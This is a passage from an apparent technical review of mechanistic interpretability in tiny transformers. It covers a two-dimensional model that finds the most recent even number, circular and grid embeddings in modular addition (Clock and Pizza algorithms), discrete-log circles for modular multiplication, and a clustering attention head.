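All these conditions concern one direction in the plane, that of the plus-sign queries. The even numbers should have nearly equal coordinates in that direction, so the model can use the other direction to tell them apart. Two dimensions are therefore just enough for one head to select a number by parity and recency while preserving its identity.

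Long runs of odd numbers are the hardest case and are rare in the training data. The last even number is seven tokens before the plus sign in only 0.07% of cases. Each evaluation during training used 400 windows (50 batches of eight), about 92 of which end in a plus sign, so this case should appear about once in 15 evaluations. A model could therefore fail on it and still show a near-zero error. Running the model on every possible context would settle the question, since only 36 million sequences of seven tokens can precede a final plus sign.

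### The output plane

After attention, the vector z_i passes through the MLP and the unembedding. Mahajne and Moldwin treat these steps as one output network that assigns 12 probabilities to each point in the plane. In the upper half of their map, no number is strongly favoured and the plus sign is the most likely token, as it is after any number in the data. The lower half has one zone for each even number, where that number's probability is close to 1. Odd numbers have no zones because an odd number is never the most likely next token.

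Before attention, most number embeddings lie in the upper, indifferent region. The plus sign embeddings lie in the lower half, so the model already predicts an even number after a plus sign. The head has to add a vector that moves the plus sign into the correct even number's zone.

Mahajne and Moldwin also plot the values on this map and find them in the same order as the zones. They point out that the map is made for z_i, and compare the plot to the logit lens, a method that applies a large model's unembedding to vectors from intermediate layers. A value is a displacement, so its own place on the map does not determine the prediction. If the head copies the value of an even number at position j to a plus sign at position i, the result is

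z_i = x_+ + p_i + W_V x_j + W_V p_j

where x_+ is the embedding of the plus sign. Both positions affect where the vector lands. With eight positions there are 28 possible pairs in which j comes before i, so each zone has to contain 28 landing points, or 168 for all six numbers. This is another reason for the ladder to be short, because a long one would scatter the 28 points over several zones.

The MLP's contribution is harder to see because the map combines its effect with that of the unembedding. Without the MLP, any two even numbers that the model can tell apart would be equally likely only along a straight line. But all even numbers should be equally likely after a number, and the vectors at those positions are spread over a large area, so the MLP must correct for this. It can do so by moving the whole area towards one point, where the unembedding's biases alone could produce the right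 distribution. The limit that a small d places on distributions therefore does no harm here. The map doesn't show whether the trained MLP works this way.

### Tracing one sequence

Mahajne and Moldwin follow the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the model. The right answer is 6. The sequence is a good test of recency because 4 occurs twice and 6 only once, so a head that attended equally to all even numbers would give 4 two-thirds of its attention.

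The first step selects eight of the 96 combined embeddings, one for each position, and turns them into queries, keys and values. The head then compares the final plus sign's query with all eight keys. The table illustrates this with made-up scores, in which even numbers get 14 from their token, other tokens get 0, and each position adds 2 more than the one before.

| Position | Token | Token part | Position part | Score | Attention |
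|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | below 0.01% |
| 2 | + | 0 | 4 | 4 | below 0.01% |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | below 0.01% |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | below 0.01% |
| 7 | + | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0.03% |

In the trained model, too, the 6 at position 4 has the highest score. The attention output at position 7 is almost a copy of the value vector of that 6. Adding this output to the embedding of the final plus sign moves it into the zone for 6, and the model predicts 6.

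The model also makes a prediction at every other position. For the plus sign at position 2, the only even number the head can attend to is the 4 at position 0. The head copies its value, and the sum lands in the zone for 4, the actual next token. At the six positions that hold numbers, the attention output moves the embedding towards the indifferent region, and the most likely next token is a plus sign.

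### The learning curve

The loss falls steeply over the first 2,000 steps and more slowly afterwards. The rule error is the share of plus signs after which the model's top prediction is wrong. Over the 20,000 steps, it falls from about 90%, the level of random guessing among 12 tokens, to nearly zero.

The two measures need not fall at the same time because of how the data is generated. The table gives the lowest loss a model can reach at each stage of knowledge when the answer is visible to the model.

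| What the model has learned | Loss | Rule error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.48 | 92% |
| How frequent each token is | 2.36 | 100% |
| That an even number follows a plus sign | 2.17 | 83% |
| The full rule | 1.76 | 0% |

A model that has learned only the token frequencies always predicts a plus sign, which is never correct after another plus sign. A model that has learned to expect an even number may still predict the wrong one of the six. The loss can therefore fall by 0.31 while the rule error hardly improves.

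The animations suggest that training proceeds in roughly this order. At the start, the points are scattered at random and the output map is nearly uniform. The plus sign moves away from the numbers within the first few thousand steps, which is enough for the model to learn what kind of token follows a plus sign. Even and odd numbers become firmly separated between steps 5,000 and 10,000. The ladder of positions forms gradually throughout training. On the output map, broad regions appear as the model learns the token frequencies, and later sharpen into zones.

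The animations do not show which of these changes causes the rule error to fall. Each is of little use without the other, because the head must select the right number and that number's value must lead to the right zone. One could test this dependence by taking a model from step 5,000, replacing only its W_Q and W_K with those from the end of training, and checking whether the error falls.

### Does the geometry imply an algorithm?

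Mahajne and Moldwin summarise the computation as a procedure:

1. Encode each token and its position as one point in the plane.
2. Detect the operator, whose query differs from those of the numbers.
3. Retrieve the last even number by comparing that query with all the keys.
4. Form the attention vector, which for a plus sign is nearly the value of that number.
5. Add this vector to the embedding, which moves it into the right output zone.

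The output network then converts the location into a prediction. Attention weights alone would give a less complete account. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that attention patterns are not enough to interpret even two-layer transformers that process nested brackets, because many different patterns can solve the task. The same is true of finding the last even number. In "8 + 8 5 +", the head can attend to either 8, or to both, and still pass on an 8.

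Drawings of internal vectors can also mislead by showing patterns that the network doesn't use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, distinguishes information that an observer can find in a network from information that the network uses. The bunching of the odd numbers may be an example of the first kind only. It is the most striking feature of the embeddings after the isolated plus sign, yet the procedure would work just as well if the odd numbers were spread out, as long as their keys scored low.

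The two-dimensional model is less prone to this problem than a large one. All its vectors are visible and the equations connecting them are known, so anyone can calculate that the 6 supplies most of the attention output in the traced sequence. But the procedure is a claim about all inputs, with parity, recency and identity as the properties that matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim that need different evidence. Observations support claims about what occurs together, and interventions support claims about what happens on average when one changes something inside the model. Counterfactual claims, about how the output for one particular input would have differed, need more evidence than either. According to the paper, these are mostly out of reach in a large model. In a deterministic model with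 250 parameters, one can test them by rerunning the same input with a single vector changed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, makes such interventions a condition for calling an analysis mechanistic. Mahajne and Moldwin check that each step of the trace looks as expected, but they do not alter any step. Their procedure makes clear predictions about what would happen if they did:

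| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Give all odd numbers their average embedding | Answers after plus signs stay the same |
| Swap positions 3 and 4 in the keys only | The traced sequence ends in 4 instead of 6 |
| Give the final plus sign the attention output from position 2 | The traced sequence ends in 4 instead of 6 |
| Delete the head's output | The answer no longer depends on the earlier numbers |
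| Delete the MLP | No prediction |

Only the head moves information between positions, so deleting its output must have the stated effect. The other changes might not have their stated effects. For example, if averaging the odd numbers caused errors, that would mean their small differences matter.

The procedure does not describe what the MLP computes, so it makes no prediction about it. Mahajne and Moldwin call their transformer "fully interpretable" in the title, but in the discussion they claim only "near-complete interpretability of the attention and embedding pathway". Only the narrower claim is accurate, because nearly two-thirds of the parameters are in the MLP, which they describe only by its combined effect with the unembedding. That description is still useful because a map of the plane gives the prediction for every possible z_i, but it does not explain how 32 hidden neurons produce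 the zones or why the zones lie where they do.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, describe a stricter way to extract an algorithm from a transformer. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first translate a small trained transformer into an equivalent program, in which each head's scores split into separate tables for tokens and positions, much like the two-part score above. Then they remove every part that has little effect on the output and try to replace each MLP with a known operation, such as picking the largest entry of a vector. They count the program as faithful if its top predictions match the model's at all relevant positions for at least 90% of inputs.

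This method would suit the last-even model well, because it requires that a linear map can replace each layer normalisation, and the model has none. It would also show whether any simple operation can replace the MLP. Huang and colleagues often recovered short programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, but not from models that failed on such inputs. The last-even model cannot be tested on longer inputs, because it has no embedding for a ninth position. The ladder therefore implements "find the most recent even number" only for eight positions, although the phrase describes a procedure for sequences of any length.

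Even successful interventions may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and tested each by changing internal values and comparing the effects, both passed. There is less room for such ambiguity in the head of the last-even model, because the procedure accounts for the head's whole output and does not pick out a subnetwork. The ambiguity would be a direct problem for any attempt to explain the 32 neurons of that model's MLP.

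### One model and one seed

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed a single trained model with the default seed, which they list as a limitation. Their drawings show that this model solves the task with this arrangement, but not which features of the arrangement the task requires and which happened to develop in this run. Other seeds may well lead to other arrangements.

The conditions on the scores suggest which features should recur. In any one-head solution of this kind, even numbers must outscore odd ones, later positions must outscore earlier ones, and different even numbers must lead to different zones. The ladder does not have to be straight, since only the coordinate in the direction of the queries has to increase. The odd numbers do not have to be bunched, and the zones can be in any order.

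A different architecture could solve the task differently. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a closely related task, in which a model must recall the value written most recently. Its hand-built solution uses two layers and seven dimensions. The first layer detects whether the previous position holds the latest write instruction, and the second retrieves the value. An equally valid second layer spreads its attention evenly over all write instructions of the correct type. The last-even model has no earlier layer to mark the right position, so it must rely on position embeddings that favour later tokens.

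Mahajne and Moldwin also name limitations of scale. A plane has enough room for this task with 12 tokens, but they do not expect it to be enough for more complex conditional rules, let alone language. With more layers and heads, successive updates would interact, and one could no longer describe the computation as a single push towards a zone. They suggest applying the same drawings to larger models after dimensionality reduction, but this would lose information, which the two-dimensional design avoids. They also propose training the model on other simple tasks, including mathematical and logical operations, and with different seeds.

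## Modular addition: embeddings that form grids and circles

In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a two-dimensional model on addition modulo 17 with many seeds. The embeddings tended to form either a grid or a circle.

### Why a circle suits the task

Addition modulo N keeps only the remainder after division by N. On a clock face, where N is 12, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The numbers therefore form a loop, in which 0 follows N − 1.

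We can place each number a on a circle at the angle k × a × 360°/N, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn changes nothing, the sum has the same angle as its remainder after division by N. The factor k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to N − 1 winds around the circle. If N is prime, every frequency from 1 to N − 1 puts each number at a different point. Frequencies k and N − k give mirror images, so there are eight different circles for N = 17.

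### A model that adds two points in the plane

Muşat's model receives two numbers a and b and must output their sum modulo 17. The attention is constant, so the model simply adds the two embeddings. The complete forward pass is

x = x_a + x_b,  h = ReLU(W_h x + b_h),  o = W_o h + b_o

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h has 32 hidden units and o contains the 17 logits. There are no skip connections and no normalisation. Only 34 of the model's 691 parameters are in the embeddings. The fixed sum makes the drawings simple but removes the choice of where to attend, which a model needs if it has to add only selected positions.

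The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so there are 153 distinct pairs. Muşat trained on a random 80% of them and kept the rest, about 31 pairs, for validation. Training lasted 2,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with a learning rate of 0.01. At the strongest setting, weight decay shrank every parameter by 1% at each step.

A grid can solve much of this task. Suppose the number at column i and row j is i + 4j, so that the first row holds 0 to 3, the second 4 to 7, and so on up to 16. Then 6 is at (2, 1) and 9 is at (1, 2), and adding their coordinates gives (3, 3). The pairs 5 + 10 and 7 + 8 also give (3, 3), and all three have the answer 15. So when a pair is missing from training, the model has often learned the answer for its point from other pairs. But 16 + 16, which also equals 15 modulo 17, is the only pair that gives (0, 8), so if it is missing from training, the model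 has no other pair from which to learn the answer for that point.

Muşat counted a run as a circle if the embedding furthest from the origin was less than 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. In each of the remaining runs, Muşat compared each of the 153 pairs with the pair whose vector sum was closest, and counted an imperfection if their answers differed. The table gives the results for 100 seeds per setting. The weight decays are the four for which Muşat also shows individual runs, matched to the results in increasing order.

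| Weight decay | Circles | Accuracy of circles | Accuracy of other runs | Imperfections in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 18.2% | 102.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 72.7 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 65.9% | 51.6% | 39.6 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 60.4% | 46.7% | 31.6 |

These are accuracies on the validation pairs, where guessing would get about 6%. At every setting that produced circles, the runs with circles were more accurate than the others. Among the other runs, those with fewer imperfections were more accurate. The correlation between the number of imperfections and accuracy ranged from −0.92 without weight decay to −0.64 with the strongest weight decay.

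Muşat calls the two shapes the key to successful generalisation. Comparing runs within each setting supports this, but comparing across settings supports it less clearly. Raising the setting from 0.6 to 1.0 produced more circles and cleaner grids, yet average accuracy over all 100 runs fell from about 53% to 49%. Even the runs that formed circles got more than a third of unseen pairs wrong at both settings.

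### Two forces between sums

Muşat explains the shapes by how the vector sums of training pairs push and pull each other during training. Let x and y be two of these sums, a distance r apart.

The first tendency is clustering. If the two pairs have different answers, the classifier needs a boundary between x and y. The logits have to change by a certain amount over the distance r, so their slope is proportional to 1/r, and so is the gradient that pushes the points apart. If the answers are the same, both points probably lie in the same decision region and move towards its centre, which Muşat approximates as a constant pull towards each other. The force on x is then

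- g_r (x − y)/r² if the answers differ
- g_a (y − x)/r if the answers are the same

where g_r and g_a are constants.

The second tendency, alignment, depends on weight decay, which keeps the biases of the hidden units small. The line where each unit switches on therefore passes close to the origin, and for a given length, only the direction of the unit's weight vector can vary. The unit's output at y is largest when this vector points toward y. Such a unit also responds to any other sum x on the same side of the origin, which helps the prediction for x if x and y have the same answer and hurts it otherwise. Muşat therefore adds a force on x when x · y is positive, equal to f_a y/|y| if the answers match and −f_a y/|y| if they differ. The force is zero when x · y is not positive.

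For example, suppose x = (3, 4), y = (3, 0) and all three constants are 1. If the answers differ, clustering contributes (0, 0.25) and alignment contributes (−1, 0), so x turns away from the direction of y. If the answers match, clustering contributes (0, −1) and alignment contributes (1, 0), so x turns towards the direction of y. Both embeddings that make up x receive the same force.

To test whether these forces are enough to produce the shapes, Muşat simulated 17 particles in a plane, one for each number, using only the formulas, without a classifier or a loss. The particles started at random positions and took 100 small steps, with rescaling to keep their mean at zero and their spread constant. They formed circles, grids and imperfect grids. The table shows the results of 100 simulations for each strength of the alignment force.

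| f_a | Circles | Other shapes | Average grid imperfections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 35.5 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 83 | 36.3 |
| 2.0 | 56 | 44 | 42.9 |

With f_a = 1, the numbers are close to those of the model trained with the strongest weight decay, which had 18 circles and 31.6 imperfections. The simulation shows that the two forces can produce these shapes, but not that they are the forces in the network, because Muşat did not compare the formulas with the gradients during training.

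The alignment force also doesn't reproduce every effect of weight decay. A larger f_a led to more circles but also to more imperfections, whereas stronger weight decay in the network led to fewer imperfections. This is consistent with Muşat's account, in which weight decay should also strengthen clustering, because it keeps the weights small and the boundaries wide, so that distant points are still pushed. Without weight decay, the classifier can fit the current positions with very narrow boundaries, and the embeddings get stuck.

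### The same task in 128 dimensions

Researchers had already found circles in larger networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The model has 128 dimensions, four heads and 512 hidden units, with no layer normalisation. It was trained on 30% of all ordered pairs and quickly reached 100% accuracy on them, but accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

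Nanda and colleagues looked for structure in the embeddings with a Fourier transform, which splits any function of the input number into waves of different frequencies. A cosine and a sine wave of the same frequency place the numbers on a circle. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The model therefore had several circles in its 128 dimensions, while Muşat's plane has room for only one.

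According to their analysis, the attention and MLP layers use the angle-sum formulas to compute the cosine and sine of w(a + b), where w = 360° × k/113. The unembedding turns these into a logit for each candidate answer c that is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine is 1 for the right answer, but with a single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answer would reach 0.998. Adding the cosines for several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones better, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency usually score lower at another.

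Nanda and colleagues also tested this explanation by intervention. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly.

They then used the five frequencies to look back at training. One measure, the restricted loss, keeps only these frequencies in the logits. Another, the excluded loss, removes them and is calculated on the training pairs, so it rises as the model comes to depend on them. Training had three phases:

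| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The training loss fell without help from the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised solution and the test loss fell suddenly |

So the circles formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. However, both measures require the final frequencies, so researchers could not have used them to predict the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also reports a later explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly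 predicted "ungrokking", where a model that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on less data.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) showed that a network with circular embeddings can add in more than one way. The paper uses the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings to add their angles and gives another point on the circle. The alternative, the "Pizza", averages the two embeddings, so the result usually lies inside the circle.

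The average still contains the answer. With w for the angle between consecutive numbers, it equals

(x_a + x_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor is a length that depends on the difference between a and b, and a negative value flips the point to the other side of the origin. The second factor is a direction that depends only on a + b. Adding N to the sum turns this direction by a multiple of 180°, which leaves the line through the origin unchanged. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line, and the plane divides into slices like those of a pizza.

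Take 9 + 5 modulo 12, with 30° between neighbours. The number 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.866, 0.5). The Clock calculates

- cosine: 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine: (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

This is the point at 60°, which represents the number 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 1 and 3, are both 0.866.

The Pizza averages the two points and gets (−0.433, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. The line for the answer 2 runs through 30° and 210°, so the point is on the right line. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle, so that opposite points give the same result. Zhong and colleagues give a way to do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. For an average (X, Y), it is

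α = |X| − |Y|,  β = (|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/√2

and the logit of c is α cos(wc) + β sin(wc). Here α is 0.183 and β is 0.354. The logit of 2 is 0.398, ahead of 3 with 0.354 and 1 with 0.335.

Both methods give the right answer, but only the Pizza's margin depends on how far apart the inputs are:

| Pair (answer 2) | Clock result | Clock margin | Pizza average | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.134 | (0.866, 0.5) | 0.088 |
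| 9 + 5 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.134 | (−0.433, −0.25) | 0.044 |
| 4 + 10 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.134 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the origin, and the Pizza algorithm can't determine which line the average belongs to. If N is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. In a network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues found that keeping one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%.

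Muşat's model has to work with one circle, and its hidden units receive only the sum of the embeddings. In the runs that formed a circle, the decision regions were slices starting at the origin. For N = 17, there are 17 nearly opposite pairs, one for each answer. Their sums form a small ring around the origin, at 9% of the greatest possible distance from it. The 17 answers are so close together there that errors on unseen pairs are to be expected, which probably explains part of the circles' low accuracy.

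### What a circle leaves open

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary learned attention. Both had almost perfectly circular embeddings, so a plot of the embeddings would not have distinguished them, but their logits did. With fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. For each of three circles taken alone, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

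They also measured how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The responses are the same in a Pizza, which uses only the embeddings' average, but differ in a Clock, which multiplies them. The average similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with learned attention. When they mixed the two kinds of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

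By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings. The share was about 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail how those networks add.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. Each hidden neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle of its frequency. For N = 17, the neighbours of 5 are 4 and 6 at frequency 1, but 12 and 15 at frequency 5. The right answer is the one that belongs to the active groups at every frequency. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders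 after several divisions. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of N is enough to separate the right answer from the others by a clear margin. In trained networks of both types, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically with N.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They looked at the inputs to all hidden neurons that share a frequency. They prove that if each input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the inputs together form either a disc, as in the Pizza, or a torus. This assumption already excludes the Clock's circle, so the theorem alone can't rule out the Clock, and the evidence against it comes from trained networks. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example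 of the Clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation for one frequency, and the points formed a disc.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. By this measure, the difference between fixed and learned attention was about a tenth of the difference between adding the two embeddings and feeding them in side by side, but it was more than half by the older measure of how similarly the logits respond to the two embeddings. With learned attention, a few neurons also contained a wave in a + b, which requires the kind of multiplication that defines the Clock. Networks with fixed and learned attention therefore seem to share most of their geometry, but learned attention adds some multiplication that fixed attention cannot.

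### Why these shapes and not others

A circle is a good solution, but this does not explain why training finds it. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) propose that the task's symmetry is the cause. Modular addition is commutative, so a + b = b + a, and associative, so (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). They measured how much a model's predictions violated these rules. In 20 runs per task, the models generalised once the violation fell below a certain level, and the orderly geometry usually became visible only later.

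They also give a mathematical argument for the circle. If the numbers lie on a closed curve on which addition still works, that curve must be equivalent to a circle. In more than two dimensions, the curve can be a closed helix that combines several frequencies, a shape related to the number helices that other researchers have found in language models. But the argument assumes a closed curve, so it explains the circle only if a grid has already been ruled out.

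Muşat's model is a useful test of this account because it is perfectly commutative by design. It formed a circle in at most 18 of 100 runs, and without weight decay it got only 18% of unseen pairs right. Commutativity is therefore not enough to produce either the circle or good generalisation, so on this account both must depend mostly on associativity.

Hwang and Park's best evidence is that penalising violations of the two rules made models generalise sooner, by up to a factor of 100 in runs without weight decay. But the penalty also gives the model information about pairs it has not seen. If 3 + 8 is in the training data and 8 + 3 is not, requiring equal predictions for both nearly supplies the missing answer. The faster learning therefore shows that enforcing the symmetries helps, but it is weaker evidence that models generalise by discovering them in ordinary training.

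Similar patterns appeared in other tasks. Models that learned the distances between points in a network formed embeddings in the shape of that network, such as a path or a lattice.

The role of weight decay remains disputed. The models of Nanda and colleagues did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Hwang and Park's two-layer MLP reached perfect accuracy without weight decay. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Hwang and Park trained on 80% of the pairs, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30%. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay before generalisation disappears with enough data.

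Other researchers ask how a network selects its frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies within each neuron of a two-layer network, in which a frequency's initial strength and the alignment of its waves determine whether it wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes existing theories of this kind for assuming waves from the beginning, and instead derives the waves from the statistics of the training data. Neither account covers Muşat's grids, which are not made of single waves.

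### Multiplication needs a different order

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication also use a few simple circles, but the circles appear only when the numbers are taken out of their natural order and rearranged. Earlier studies had found that these networks use all frequencies about equally, which seemed to rule out such circles.

If N is prime, the powers of a suitable number run through every nonzero number modulo N. Modulo 17, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2 and 6, after which they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is its place in this list, counted from zero. Multiplying two numbers means adding their discrete logarithms modulo 16. For example, 5 and 4 have logarithms 5 and 12, which add to 17, or 1 modulo 16. This is the logarithm of 3, and 5 × 4 = 20 is 3 modulo 17. A model that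 places the nonzero numbers on a circle in this order can therefore multiply them in the same way that it would add numbers placed in their usual order.

Nguyen trained the transformer of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, and analysed it in both orders:

| | Natural order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of frequencies (0 = even, 1 = maximal) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
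| Key frequencies in the embeddings | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. At some of these, several numbers share the same point on the circle. At frequency 56, which is half of 112, the numbers alternate between two opposite points, so their positions show only whether the logarithm is even or odd. The network must use the other frequencies to distinguish logarithms that are both even or both odd.

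Nguyen found the same kind of structure for ten primes between 59 and 113 and, for 113, in about 80% of the seeds. The evidence for the algorithm is weaker than it is for addition, because Nguyen did not remove the key frequencies to see whether the predictions failed.

If N is not prime, reordering the numbers around a circle is not enough to turn every multiplication into a rotation. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplying by 3 loses information, which a rotation never does. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) propose that a network first sorts the numbers by their greatest common divisor with N. The numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Under multiplication modulo 15, these four form a small circle in the order 6, 3, 9, 12, where each step multiplies by 3. The number 6 acts like 1, since multiplying any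 of the four by 6 leaves it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer for multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The numbers fall into eight classes, and within each of the larger ones, a small share of the possible frequencies accounted for more than 94% of the energy in the embeddings. The numbers in a class do not always fit on one circle. The 80 numbers that share no factor larger than 1 with 165 form a combination of loops of length 2, 4 and 10, and no single loop runs through all of them. The main analysis covers one seed, and the proposal in this form applies only to moduli that are not divisible by any square larger than 1.

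## Watching a two-dimensional model train on sums of selected positions

Muşat's model never has to learn where to attend. *Clustering Head* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2024) trains a two-dimensional model on a task that requires it to learn this. The model reads 12 tokens, each a number from 0 to p − 1, and must output the sum of the first five modulo p, ignoring the other seven. Most experiments use p = 2, where the answer is 1 if the first five tokens contain an odd number of 1s, and some use p = 3. The researchers built software, which they call a visual sandbox, that draws every layer throughout training.

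Ordinary modular addition led to circles because each number needed its own angle. With only two or three numbers, a model can count how often each one occurs.

### One query and two normalisations

Let e_i be the sum of the token and position embeddings at position i. The model computes

n_i = e_i / |e_i|

s = Σ_i α_i W_V n_i, where α_i is the softmax of q · n_i / √2

h = s + MLP(s / |s|)

The first line is RMSNorm scaled to length 1 instead of √2, so all the combined embeddings (24 for p = 2) lie on a circle. The query q is one learned vector shared by all sequences. The model needs no key matrix because q could absorb it, so the head has only six parameters, two in q and four in W_V. No residual path bypasses the head, so the MLP receives information about the sequence only through the vector s. The model normalises s again before the MLP. The logits are the dot products of h with the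 token embeddings, which also serve as the unembedding.

### Six clusters

In the ideal solution that Odonnat and colleagues describe, the head ignores the last seven positions and treats the first five alike. The vector s then depends only on how often each number occurs among the first five tokens. The number of different counts for k relevant tokens is

(p + k − 1)! / (k! (p − 1)!)

For k = 5, this gives 6 clusters when p = 2 and 21 when p = 3. So the 4,096 possible sequences of zeros and ones end up at only six points. Odonnat and colleagues call a head that groups sequences this way a clustering head.

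One can choose weights by hand that come very close to this. Let the token embeddings be (0, 1) for 0 and (0, −1) for 1. Let the position embedding be (1, 0) at the first five positions and (−20, 0) at the last seven. After normalisation, a 0 at an early position is at (0.71, 0.71) and a 1 is at (0.71, −0.71). At a late position, both tokens are within 3° of (−1, 0), because the long position vector leaves almost nothing of the token. With the query (6, 0), all five early positions get the same score, and the last seven together get only 0.1% of the attention. If W_V is the identity matrix, s has these values:

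| Number of 1s | s | Direction | Right answer | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.42) | 31° | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.14) | 11° | 0 | 31% |
| 3 | (0.71, −0.14) | −11° | 1 | 31% |
| 4 | (0.71, −0.42) | −31° | 0 | 16% |
| 5 | (0.71, −0.71) | −45° | 1 | 3% |

The attention head only counts, so the MLP has to compute the modular part. It must give alternating outputs for six neighbouring clusters, which requires fitting five boundaries into a 90° angle.

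### The solutions that training finds

Trained models differ from the ideal solution in three ways. In some, the head also attends to some of the last seven positions. The value matrix can correct this. If one of these positions has nearly the same weight and the same value whether it holds a 0 or a 1, it shifts all sequences by about the same amount and the six clusters remain. Odonnat and colleagues call this value collapse.

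Other models learn only some of the invariances and form more clusters than necessary. For example, a head that distinguishes the tokens at one late position produces 12 clusters, and one that treats the fifth position differently from the first four produces 10. The MLP can still map every cluster to the right answer, but it has more boundaries to fit. Odonnat and colleagues call the third group fuzzy constructions, which have irregular arrangements but still generalise well.

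A head that finds the right positions may still weight them unequally. In one model, the head attended mainly to the 1s among the first five tokens. The model can still count the 1s this way as long as the 0s get some attention. If the 0s got none, one 1 and five 1s would give the same average. If each 1 gets three times the weight of each 0, the share of attention on 1s is 0%, 43%, 67%, 82%, 92% and 100% for zero to five 1s, so the six clusters remain distinct but are no longer evenly spaced.

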